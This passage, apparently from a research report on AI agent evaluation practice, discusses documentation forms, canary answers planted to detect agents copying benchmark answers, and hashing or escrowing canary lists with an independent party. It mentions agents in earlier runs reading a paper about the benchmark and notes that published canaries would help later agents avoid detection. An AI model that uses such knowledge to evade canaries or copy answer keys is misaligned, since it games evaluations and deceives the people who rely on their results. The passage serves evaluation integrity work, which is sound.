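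Longer forms take more effort, however, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have seldom adopted documentation they have to complete by hand. Their system extracts information automatically from published material, which can't work for boundary evidence that nobody publishes. It may be better for the harness to write most of the entry. It often already has the network rules and the start and end times of each run, and evaluators could have it collect the probe results. The evaluator would still have to explain anything unusual.

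Nobody has yet tested the rule for combining the three routes. Angulo and colleagues wrote it after seeing where their coders disagreed, and they haven't studied whether evaluators can complete the form correctly or whether readers understand it. Completing the form should be easier than coding someone else's report, because evaluators know which harness and network settings they used. But they still have to decide which routes apply, which is where the coders disagreed most often. Angulo and colleagues plan a further study of both the rule and the form.

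Readers need to know how many canaries there were, how many matches would have flagged a run, and how many turned up, but publishing the canaries' values or positions would help later agents avoid them. Agents do read such material, as those in the July runs read the ExploitGym paper. Even knowing that a benchmark contains false answers might lead an agent to double-check whatever it copies.

If an evaluator changes the canaries and their positions for every run, publishing the old ones afterwards does little harm. Canaries in a public answer key are harder to replace, so the evaluator can publish a hash of the canary list before the run and keep the list secret until the benchmark is retired. In their framework, Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to disclose any use of canaries or hashes.

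Until then, readers have to trust the evaluator's result unless someone independent has seen the list. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave sensitive details out of a public report if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then vouches for them in the report. They meant this for dangerous biological information, but the same arrangement would work for canaries. The independent party could also inspect the traffic logs, which can't be published in full because they contain passwords and copies of the answers.
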